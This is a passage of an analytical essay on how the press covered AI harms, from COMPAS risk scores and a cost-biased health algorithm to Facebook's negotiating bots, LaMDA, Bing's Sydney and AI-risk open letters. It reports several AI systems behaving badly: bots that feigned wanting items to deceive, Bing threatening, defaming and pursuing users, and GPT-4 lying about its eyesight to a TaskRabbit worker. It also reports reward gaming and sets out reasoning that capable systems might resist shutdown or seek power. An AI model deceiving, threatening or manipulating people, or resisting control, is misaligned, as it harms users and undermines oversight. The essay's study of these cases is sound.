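Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. A month earlier, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) had proved a more general result for scores with any number of levels. A score can be calibrated and have balanced errors only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the score predicts perfectly. The result holds however the score is produced, so it also applies to a human judge's risk estimates.

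At the end of the year ProPublica covered these proofs itself, under the headline *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The bias is inevitable only if the scores must be calibrated. A county that gives up calibration can balance the error rates, and Chouldechova tried this on the Broward data by changing how the scores were interpreted. Among Black defendants flagged as risky, the share who reoffended rose from 63% to 69%, while the figure for white defendants stayed at 59%. ProPublica suggested that such a revision need not sacrifice "the ability to predict future crimes". But Chouldechova's formula implies that if the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the white rate of 23%, the score would miss about half of Black reoffenders, up from 28%.

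Mathematics can't settle which kind of fairness matters more. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought it hard to call a score fair if it meant different things for different races, but they did not think the unequal errors were acceptable either. They suggested changing what happens to the people the score flags, perhaps by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring, so that a false positive no longer puts anyone in jail.

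### Harms that a reporter can check

In Entman's terms, *Machine Bias* defined the problem as errors that fell more heavily on Black defendants. It could not fully explain the cause because Northpointe kept its calculations secret. It held the company responsible, along with officials who had adopted the scores before anyone tested them properly. It did not campaign for a single remedy, but it quoted a law professor who wanted courts to bar the scores unless both sides could see all the data behind them. That year, Broward County went on using COMPAS, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld its use in sentencing.

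The investigation still gave the public a look at risk scores that almost nobody outside the company had examined. ProPublica also released its data, which gave critics more to work with than most stories about AI do. Researchers could check its work, find its mistakes and prove theorems about the disagreement over fairness.

Bias became the best-documented harm from AI in the press partly because reporters could investigate it this way. They could find victims and report what had happened to them. Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, had a plea deal for a year in county jail until the judge saw his scores and gave him two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that without COMPAS, which suggests the scores had added six months. Reporters could also get the records, and ProPublica chose Broward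 partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The central test needed only a table with four boxes, an approach the reporters took from a 2006 study by a Salvation Army researcher. There was also a company that could respond to the accusation of bias.

A reporter who wanted to investigate misalignment in 2016 had almost none of the kind of material ProPublica had for *Machine Bias*. In June, a month after that story ran, researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that became a standard reference in the field. Its main example was an imaginary cleaning robot that, if rewarded for seeing no mess, might disable its own vision. Nobody had built the robot, so there were no victims to interview and no county records to request. An editor could therefore choose the COMPAS story without judging which danger was greater.

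A finding that is easy to check may still get little coverage. ProPublica's own analysis found that 61% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, but only 48% of women with high scores did. By Northpointe's standard, this was a worse failure than anything in the racial comparison, because a high score meant a lower risk for women than for men. The finding came from the same records, but ProPublica put it in the technical write-up and left it out of the main story. Race was already central to the American debate about prisons, and that probably shaped the coverage as much as the data did.

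### The Gender Shades audit

The same conditions helped a second investigation reach the press in February 2018. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that face-detection software worked on her only when she wore a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They ran them through programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Each program misclassified no more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

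Buolamwini and Gebru needed no help from the companies because politicians' photographs are public and anyone could pay to use the programs. The New York Times reported the audit under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". The audit tested only how well the programs could classify faces by gender, not whether they could recognise a person, but the headline was right that they worked best for white men.

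Unlike the dispute over COMPAS, this problem had a fairly simple remedy, because better data could largely fix it. The faces developers used to train and test such programs were mostly those of lighter-skinned people, and a program can improve on darker-skinned women without getting worse for anyone else. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later in 2018, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17% for IBM, 4% for Megvii and 2% for Microsoft. News stories called both problems bias, although no amount of data would remove the conflict in the COMPAS scores unless prediction became perfect.

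### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about how to count errors, but both judged the score by who was arrested again. Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests of Black people than of white people who commit the same offences. If so, some of the score's correct predictions reflected policing rather than crime, and neither side could detect this from arrest data alone.

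Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a similar fault in medicine and had the data to trace it to its source. American hospitals wanted to give extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses, to the patients with the greatest medical needs, and used a commercial algorithm to choose patients. The developer had trained it to predict each patient's costs in the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more.

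Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty, difficulty getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors may all contribute. The algorithm therefore ranked Black patients as less needy than they were. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be put forward, the Black share would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

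The algorithm would have passed the kind of test Northpointe favoured, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, since the costs themselves were misleading. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of cost and illness instead, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients fell by 84%. They kept the rest of the method the same and gave the algorithm no information about race.

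This is the same fault that made OpenAI's boat circle the lagoon. In both cases the developers rewarded something that usually goes with what they wanted, and the system did well by that measure. But the health algorithm only ranked patients, so it could not discover new ways to raise its score, as the boat did, and a hospital could stop using it. It's also debatable how far the algorithm departed from what its makers intended, because the care programmes existed partly to save money. The study is good evidence that a convenient target can do widespread harm without anyone noticing, but weak evidence about whether people could lose control of a more capable system.

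The press presented the study mainly as a story about discrimination. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) and Lecher's *A health care algorithm affecting millions is biased against black patients* (2019) both mention race in the headline but not cost. A press summary by KFF Health News, *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019), quoted Obermeyer saying the algorithm let healthier white patients "cut in line". This framing followed the paper, whose title names racial bias and whose main finding was the harm to Black patients.

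Some of the coverage also explained the cause. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the program overlooked Black patients because their recorded costs matched those of healthier white people. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gave the most attention to the choice of target. One of the researchers, Sendhil Mullainathan, taught at the business school at the time. Readers of either article could learn that the algorithm had predicted the wrong thing, but the headlines did not indicate that the same mistake could occur in a system that had nothing to do with race.

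The difference matters for the remedy. A hospital that thought the problem was purely racial might add points to Black patients' scores but keep predicting cost. It would still miss sick white patients who seldom see a doctor, because their care doesn't cost much either.

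## Chatbots that said alarming things, 2017 to 2023

Three stories about AI systems between 2017 and 2023 relied on transcripts of what the systems had written, which were much easier to get than the thousands of court records ProPublica's reporters had used. Readers can find a transcript disturbing without any statistics. But a transcript rarely shows why the system produced those words, so reporters had to find the explanation elsewhere or do without one.

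### Facebook's negotiating bots

In June 2017 *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper by researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology, described a bot that haggles. It plays a game in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls. The items are worth different numbers of points to each player, neither can see the other's values, and both may end up with nothing if they can't agree. The researchers first trained the bot to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they had it practise against another bot and rewarded it for scoring points.

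When both bots kept learning, their messages drifted away from English. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking in their own language* printed a sample, in which one bot wrote "You I everything else" and a row of full stops. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explaining that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they stopped one of the two from learning and regularly retrained the other on the human negotiations. Their paper mentions the problem only briefly.

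The story became news around the world more than a month later. According to one headline collected in The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017), Facebook's engineers panicked and pulled the plug. NDTV's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* repeated a report that "things got out of hand". Batra publicly criticised the coverage on July 31. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM pointed out that the researchers had reprogrammed the bots and carried on, and The Independent reported that nobody had panicked.

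The headlines correctly reported that the bots' messages had become unreadable and that the researchers had put a stop to it, but they got the researchers' motive wrong and so presented a badly chosen reward as a narrowly averted revolt. Some of the alarming articles did include the real cause of the unreadable messages. IBTimes UK, for example, reported that the bots had no reward for using English, then quoted a robotics professor who warned that military bots of this kind "could be lethal". The article contained the same lesson as OpenAI's boat race, but nothing in it suggested that this was the point.

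Most of the headlines also left out a stranger result, which was that the bots sometimes asked for items they had no use for so that they could give them up later. In one negotiation, a bot that could score points only from the two hats first demanded everything except the ball, then settled for the hats and got the maximum score. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. "Deceive" may be too strong, because the bot chose messages by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go and picking whatever scored best on average. A greedy opening demand can score well even if the bot doesn't model what the other player believes. Still, a system rewarded only for results had found a misleading tactic by itself, which bears more directly on misalignment than garbled English does.

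### LaMDA and the question of consciousness

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to the company's experimental chatbot LaMDA in autumn 2021. He was testing it for hate speech, according to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022). He came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. Tiku (2022) broke the story in the Washington Post in June with *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, and Lemoine published an "interview" in which LaMDA described loneliness and a fear of being turned off. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and later fired him. A spokesperson said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it", according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*.

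In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) discloses that he and a collaborator joined several conversations into one and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's replies. The prompts matter as much as the replies. In one prompt, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A model trained to continue a conversation plausibly will tend to say yes to a question like that.

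Tiku's own story described a better test, in which she asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person and it said it did not. Lemoine said she had never treated it like one, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. If he was right, it had probably done the same for him. Someone could have measured this tendency, called sycophancy, by asking LaMDA the question many times in different ways. But few people outside Google could use the system, so other reporters could not repeat either conversation.

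Most of the argument that followed was about consciousness. Ars Technica (2022) described a "social media firestorm" on the subject. Nobody can settle that question from a transcript, because a model trained on human writing can produce a moving account of loneliness whether or not it feels anything. Some journalists covered other concerns. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, reported that experts who dismissed the claim also saw big problems in the field, and Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy* pointed readers to "other, more pressing issues" with the model.

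Google had assigned Lemoine to test LaMDA for hate speech, but what he found got much less attention than his claim that it was sentient. Seven weeks after the first story, *Google's AI chatbot—sentient and similar to 'a kid that happened to know physics'* (Prater, 2022) reported his claim that LaMDA was also racist and biased. Google could have checked that claim and published the results. Reporters had been able to check the story that drew attention to the risk scores ProPublica investigated, but the debate over LaMDA settled on whether it was sentient, which nobody could answer.

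### Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to a limited group of testers. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots of people testing its limits. On Valentine's Day he talked to it for two hours. The newspaper put the story on its front page and published the whole transcript, about 10,000 words. The Irish Times also ran his column, as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023).

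Roose began by asking for the chatbot's codename and hidden instructions, which it declined to give. He then brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The bot first replied that it didn't think it had anything to hide, a reply that Pirate Wires quoted in criticizing him. When he pressed it to imagine a shadow self anyway, it warned him that "this is not the real me" (transcript quoted in Pollack, 2023), and only then wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Roose asked about the most extreme things such a self might want. The bot named engineering a virus and stealing nuclear codes, and a safety filter deleted the message.

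After about an hour, the bot told Roose, unprompted, that its name was Sydney, an old Microsoft codename, and that it loved him. When he replied that he was happily married, it told him he wasn't. He tried to change the subject, eventually asking for help with buying a rake. The bot gave him sensible advice about rakes, then went back to telling him it loved him.

The shadow-self exchange shows that the bot would write a dark monologue for someone who kept asking for one. The love messages are more troubling because they show it pursuing a subject that the user was trying to drop. Other outlets emphasized the monologue. Fox News reported that the bot had expressed a desire to steal nuclear codes, although it had only described what it would want if it could indulge a shadow self. Fortune (2023) reported that it wanted to "escape the chatbox". Roose was more careful, telling readers that he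 had pushed the bot out of its comfort zone, that it wasn't sentient and that it could only talk about hacking, not do it. He was also frightened, and the headline emphasized his fear.

### Threats to other users

Some testers got hostile replies to ordinary questions. One asked when the new Avatar film was showing. The bot replied that the film wasn't out yet because it was still 2022, and when the user corrected the date, it called them unreasonable and demanded an apology. The Verge's *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) reported that Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, got much the same response when he asked about a different film.

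When Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, asked Bing's chatbot what it knew about him, it called him "a threat to my security and privacy". After a user tweeted about extracting its hidden instructions, it warned him that it could expose his personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree, according to *Bing Unbound*. In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, O'Brien of the Associated Press wrote that when he asked the chatbot about its past mistakes, it compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s.

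The text the model was given helps explain these replies. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that, for each answer, Bing sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation, a set of hidden instructions and the top search results. A search for a person who had published the hidden instructions would probably return posts about the publication, and a search for Bing's mistakes would return critical news stories. The model could therefore have received material for an argument before the user wrote anything unfriendly.

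### What Microsoft and the press gave as the cause

Within days, Microsoft offered two reasons in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on its first week of testing. It wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes matched the tone of the person asking. Two days later Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day, noting that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

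This explanation fits Roose's conversation fairly well, but not O'Brien's, in which the bot turned defensive after a handful of questions. The limit was a sensible emergency measure that worked by giving the bot less time to go wrong, without addressing the cause.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the bot had declared its love, and that such things were "impossible to discover in the lab". But there had been warnings. Mollman (2023), in Fortune's *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that a user in India had posted on Microsoft's own support forum in November 2022 about similar abuse from a chatbot called Sydney. Ben Schmidt, of the company Nomic, had spotted the complaint. Fortune could not authenticate the chatbot's replies, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing an earlier Sydney in India. The Wall Street Journal later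 reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting the model into Bing without more training.

News stories gave several explanations for the Bing chatbot's behavior. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) repeated Microsoft's two reasons and added that the AI was "just stringing words together". The Verge pointed to the text the model had learned from, which included science fiction about rogue AI and teenagers' moody blog posts, and to users who steered it that way. The Washington Post's story, which The Day also ran as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, also started with word prediction as an explanation, but then quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that nobody knew exactly how to put adequate guardrails on such models. NPR's story, which WHYY carried as *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*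 (2023), stressed haste, with critics suggesting that Microsoft had rushed to beat its rivals and had not tested long conversations enough. O'Brien quoted Arvind Narayanan, who accused Microsoft of removing guardrails that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT.

Word prediction can't fully explain why Microsoft's chatbot insulted people. ChatGPT also predicted words, and had also learned from science fiction and bad-tempered forums, but it was far less likely to insult people. Of the proposed causes, only haste and missing guardrails could explain the difference, and the people proposing them had no access to Microsoft's training process. The choice of cause also determined how serious the problem looked. Axios's readers could reasonably conclude that the chatbot had shown bugs typical of a test version, while the Post's readers learned that companies were competing to release systems they did not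 fully understand.

None of the five stories used the word "misaligned". The Post came closest to the underlying worry by quoting Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who said a company might have to release a model to a million people before discovering some of what it could do.

### What alignment researchers took from Bing

The word did appear in the title of a post on an alignment forum the day before Roose's column came out. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger collected screenshots of the threats and said he was surprised at how poor the bot's later training seemed to be. Many of the failures looked new, or worse than ChatGPT's, and he didn't know why. He was scared by the possibility that Bing might use a larger model, and that this kind of behaviour might be harder to train out of larger models.

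Hubinger was right about the model. Microsoft later confirmed that it was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released when the threats began. But when OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT in March, after doing its own training, no comparable wave of threats followed. That suggests the threats had more to do with how Microsoft had prepared the model than with its size.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy and had written at length about catastrophic risk, was calmer about the bot. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he answered "yes and no" to whether it showed the first signs of the dangers he had described. His best guess was that it was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, and he did not think it had developed goals of its own. He was disturbed that nobody could clearly explain its behavior, and that companies were racing to build ever larger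 systems with little idea of what went on inside them. On this view, Sydney was alarming because one of the world's largest software companies had released it without expecting it to behave this way and then could not explain why it had.

### Role-play or misalignment

Sceptics thought the transcripts mostly showed what people had led the model to say. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor, who accepts whatever premise a partner offers and builds on it. This explains much of what the chatbots said. Roose introduced the idea of a hidden dark side, and Bing replied with a monologue in the role of a captive machine. When The Verge's reporter asked for gossip about Microsoft, Bing told a story about spying on the company's developers through their webcams, which it almost certainly could not do.

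This explanation can also account for some behavior that users didn't ask for. Characters in novels often declare love during long, intimate talks about secret feelings, and rejected lovers in novels tend to persist. In the *Avatar* argument, the model had the wrong date, and once it had written one indignant line, another was the most likely continuation.

But improvisation doesn't explain why Bing played these roles when ChatGPT usually declined them. Both models could continue a quarrel, but Bing's later training did not work well enough to prevent it. This was misalignment in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require hidden desires: Microsoft wanted a search assistant and got one that threatened its users. Microsoft did not lose control of Bing, since it changed the product within days.

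The two readings are therefore compatible. Role-play explains where the words came from, and misalignment explains why Microsoft's training didn't prevent them. They differ over how reassuring the role-play explanation is. A vengeful character is merely unpleasant if the chatbot can only write, but a chatbot that can also send email or run programs could do harm while playing the part, and the harm to the victim would be much the same whether or not it was intended.

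### How far a transcript can be trusted

A genuine transcript proves that a system can produce certain words, which is enough for some purposes, but it shows little about how often this happens. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the strange conversations were a handful among up to a million testers. He and the critics could both have been right. If a million people had one conversation each and one in 10,000 turned hostile, 100 people would have had a hostile conversation, which is a low rate for a test version but still a lot of people.

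It can also be hard to tell whether a transcript is genuine or complete. The Washington Post could not verify some of the screenshots it described. The Verge had better evidence, because its own staff had seen similar behaviour and Hutchins had reproduced the argument about the date. Even a genuine screenshot leaves out the hidden instructions and search results the model was given. Chatbots' answers to the same question vary, and Microsoft was changing Bing daily, so failing to reproduce a conversation didn't show that someone had invented it.

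Publishing the whole exchange helps, as ProPublica's release of its data did. Sceptics could quote the bot's denial that it had a shadow self only because the New York Times had printed the transcript. Asking the chatbot to explain itself is much less useful. When the Associated Press asked Bing for comment, the chatbot replied that it didn't recall comparing anyone to Hitler and that this sounded "very extreme and unlikely".

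A more reliable method is to run many conversations, vary the questions and count the results. Microsoft built a system to do this, with one program playing the user and GPT-4 checking the conversations for harmful content. But such a system counts only the harms that someone has thought to define. Microsoft acknowledged that its internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate chats. It learned about the problem from its users, and by April was calling it "conversational drift".

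## Open letters on AI danger, 2015 and 2023

Researchers who wanted to warn about AI systems that nobody had built yet had nothing to show readers like Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation, so they wrote open letters and collected signatures. The letters gave reporters a date, a text and a list of names, and in both 2015 and 2023 most of the headlines focused on the names.

### The research letter of January 2015

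On January 11, 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit less than a year old, published a four-paragraph letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It recommended more research on making sure AI systems "do what we want them to do", and it didn't ask anyone to stop anything. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun signed it, as did the three founders of DeepMind, the chief executive of Nvidia, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

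*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the research agenda attached to the letter, contains the details. It begins with near-term subjects such as unemployment, privacy and who pays when a driverless car crashes, with autonomous weapons as one item among many. It then covers ways a system might fail to do what its makers intended, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. OpenAI's boat behaved in much the same way nearly two years later.

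The second half of the agenda applied this reasoning to much more capable machines. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task may avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. It may also gather resources, because they help with almost any task. It could do both without being conscious or hating anybody. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark didn't call this outcome likely. They argued only that the chance of AI surpassing people at most mental work was more than negligible, and compared the research to home insurance.

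Little of this reasoning reached the public. The headline of the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* got the letter's request backwards, although the article mentioned jobs and quoted the line about AI doing what we want. It opened with a video of Hawking and ended with his warning, from an interview the month before, that AI could "spell the end of the human race". The letter contains no such warning. In CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", but conceded that it was decades away. IFLScience captioned its picture with a line about preventing "the creation of terminators". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, complained on the website Edge that within a day the media had described the letter as warning of a robot uprising.

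AFP's short wire story *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) did better. Along with weapons and driverless cars, it listed the danger that people might lose control of machines that "no longer align with human wishes", though it gave this danger only part of one sentence.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the best-known attack on the coverage, accused journalists of lying about the Future of Life Institute's letter and pointed out that neither the BBC nor CNET had quoted anyone who worked on it. The magazine interviewed one of those people, Bart Selman of Cornell University, who said that the letter was meant to calm fears of an AI takeover and that he was concerned about systems reaching their goals in ways nobody had anticipated. This is misalignment, which the letter's research agenda treated as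 one reason a very capable system might become hard to control, but Popular Science presented it as the sensible thing to worry about instead of a takeover. Soon afterwards, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and the magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The article reassured readers that machines probably wouldn't take over, but, like the frightening stories it criticized, it didn't explain why anyone thought they might.

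### The weapons letter of July 2015

The institute's second letter, which it presented at an AI conference in Buenos Aires that July, called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people matching a description. The proposed ban excluded cruise missiles and drones with human pilots. The signatories feared that such weapons would become cheap enough for any army, then reach terrorists and dictators through the black market.

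The second letter warned about machines that do what their owners want, such as a quadcopter that finds and kills the people its owner chose, rather than machines that don't, such as the vacuum cleaner. Journalists had already covered the first letter as a story about killer robots, which were the actual subject of the second, and some treated the two as one warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk, Hawking*, a story from Live Science, moved from *The Matrix* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* to the weapons and then to the January letter. The BBC's *Killer robots* used a picture of Hawking and repeated his remarks about the end of mankind. The BBC also asked the British defence ministry and the arms maker BAE Systems for their positions, which was more useful to a reader wondering whether a ban was possible.

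The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles from about six weeks of coverage, 594 of them in English. The campaign wanted the ban and had reason to count generously. Its list includes reprints of the same wire stories and previews of Hawking's Reddit question-and-answer session. Still, the headlines show what editors thought would attract readers. BuzzFeed described Musk and Hawking as saving us "From The Terminators", and The Verge described them as warning, with Noam Chomsky, of "impending robot wars". Computerworld was unusual in leading with AI researchers.

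Headlines were often more sensational than the articles. *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Want to Save the World From Killer Robots* (Newcomb, 2015), published by ABC News, quoted at length the letter's definition of an autonomous weapon, including what the definition excluded. A trade magazine ran a sober AP (2015) report with "Say no to Skynet" in the headline. GBH (2015), a Boston public broadcaster, carried an NPR report that credited the idea for the letter to Stuart Russell, whom most readers would not have heard of.

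Campaigners had put the phrase "killer robots" in their organisation's name, and an article in The Conversation supporting the ban used it too, so the press didn't invent it. AFP illustrated *No sci-fi joke* (2015) with a mock robot that the campaign had brought to its launch in London. The institute had Musk and Hawking on its advisory board. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015), Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, complained that the media "relentlessly focuses" on the worries of public figures, but the institute had recruited those figures partly because people listen to them. Without them, a letter about research priorities might have had no coverage.

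### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute released another open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on March 29, four months after ChatGPT came out and soon after Bing's chatbot threatened some of its testers. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they wouldn't. During the pause, the labs were to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter also called for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large collections of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

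In 2023, unlike in 2015, the press reported the request accurately. *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (Narayan, Hu and colleagues, Reuters) and *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, CNN, 2023) both mentioned the six-month pause in their first sentence. Pictures of Musk mostly replaced pictures of robots. Hawking had died in 2018, and Musk led the headlines at Reuters, CNN, the New York Times and Axios (*Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development*, 2023).

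Coverage was still weakest on how AI might cause the danger, partly because of the letter itself. It listed "loss of control of our civilization" as a risk, along with propaganda and lost jobs, but didn't explain how that might happen. The explanation was in the works cited in its notes, which few reporters on a same-day deadline would have read.

Reporters also tended to call a signatory who didn't share the fear that AI might escape control. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a critic of AI companies, appeared in the stories by Reuters, the New York Times and NPR. NPR (2023) reported that he disagreed with people who feared that machines would soon improve themselves beyond human control. He worried more about "mediocre AI" in the hands of criminals and terrorists. NPR also described ChatGPT as "simply a text generator". Its listeners therefore heard one good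 reason to doubt that AI might escape control, but not why other signatories believed it might.

Metz and Schmidt (2023), in *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.*, came closer for the New York Times. They too quoted Marcus, but they also described a test from before GPT-4's release in which the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. The testers had helped it along, and they concluded that GPT-4 could not yet survive and copy itself without people. But the anecdote shows how a text generator could act in the world, by writing to people who can do physical things for it.

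No leading lab paused. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit to a pause. Within two days the institute had posted *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), explaining that it wasn't asking for a ban on all AI research.

### Yudkowsky, Hinton and the extinction statement

On the day the pause letter came out, TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI for two decades. He hadn't signed the letter because he thought its proposal didn't go far enough. Nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI care about people, he wrote, and one that doesn't care will use the atoms they are made of for something else. He argued that it wouldn't stay inside a computer, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed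 DNA sequences. He expected everyone on Earth to die. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which governments should enforce by bombing a rogue data centre if they had to.

This article had the most complete frame, in Entman's sense, of anything published in a major magazine that spring. It identified a problem and a cause, made a judgement and proposed a remedy. Its effect on the news was mixed. The next day a Fox News correspondent asked the White House press secretary about the prediction that everyone would die, and the room laughed. The remedy was so far outside ordinary politics that people could discuss or laugh at it without considering the cause.

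Geoffrey Hinton was harder to ridicule because he had helped invent the methods behind modern AI. On May 1, the New York Times reported that he had left Google to speak freely about AI's risks. Hinton then objected that the article implied he had left to criticise Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. The Times story covered false images, lost jobs, autonomous weapons and machines that might become smarter than people. MIT Technology Review published his fuller explanation of how such machines could go wrong. He said that a machine that can set its own intermediate goals will find that getting more energy and making copies of itself help with most of them. The 2015 agenda had made the same argument, which now reached a general audience because a famous scientist had changed his mind.

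On May 30, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, issued the last warning of the spring, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that the organisers kept it to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about the nature of the risk, or about what to do, could all sign. As a result, the statement did not explain what would cause the risk or propose a remedy.

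Reporters had to fill the gap themselves. The Times mentioned that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favoured government licences for makers of the most advanced models. The BBC reported four of the eight kinds of risk described on the center's website: weapons, misinformation, power in too few hands, and people growing as dependent on machines as the humans in the film *Wall-E*. It left out the four that explain how AI might escape control: systems that game their targets, develop goals of their own, deceive people and seek power. The BBC also included a dissenter, Arvind Narayanan, who said that such warnings distracted from harms AI was already causing.

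### Whether talk of danger is marketing

Many critics thought reporters had missed a simpler story, that companies were advertising their products. They argued that a machine that might end the world must be very powerful, and therefore worth investing in. On the day of the pause letter, Reuters quoted a version of this argument from the Swedish AI researcher Johanna Björklund, who said such statements were meant to raise hype.

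The linguist Emily Bender (2024) makes this criticism most fully in *"AI safety" is AI hype*. She argues that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise describe the technology in nearly the same terms, and that both draw attention away from those who build it, sell it and profit from it. She also argues that the rules they propose tend to suit the industry. Her example is a TIME story about a report commissioned by the US government. The report recommended limits on computing power that might start just above the level of companies' existing models. It also suggested possible jail time for publishing a powerful model's inner workings, but left alone other practices, such as the companies' use of other people's creative work.

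Bender's criticism of the journalism is specific and easy to check. TIME named the report's authors only in the ninth paragraph, and the one sceptic it quoted doubted that the government would act, not that the danger was real. Her account of the argument is weaker. She writes that fear of losing control rests on a belief that the models will "combust into consciousness". Some people may believe that, but the 2015 agenda's reasoning about the vacuum cleaner doesn't require it to be conscious.

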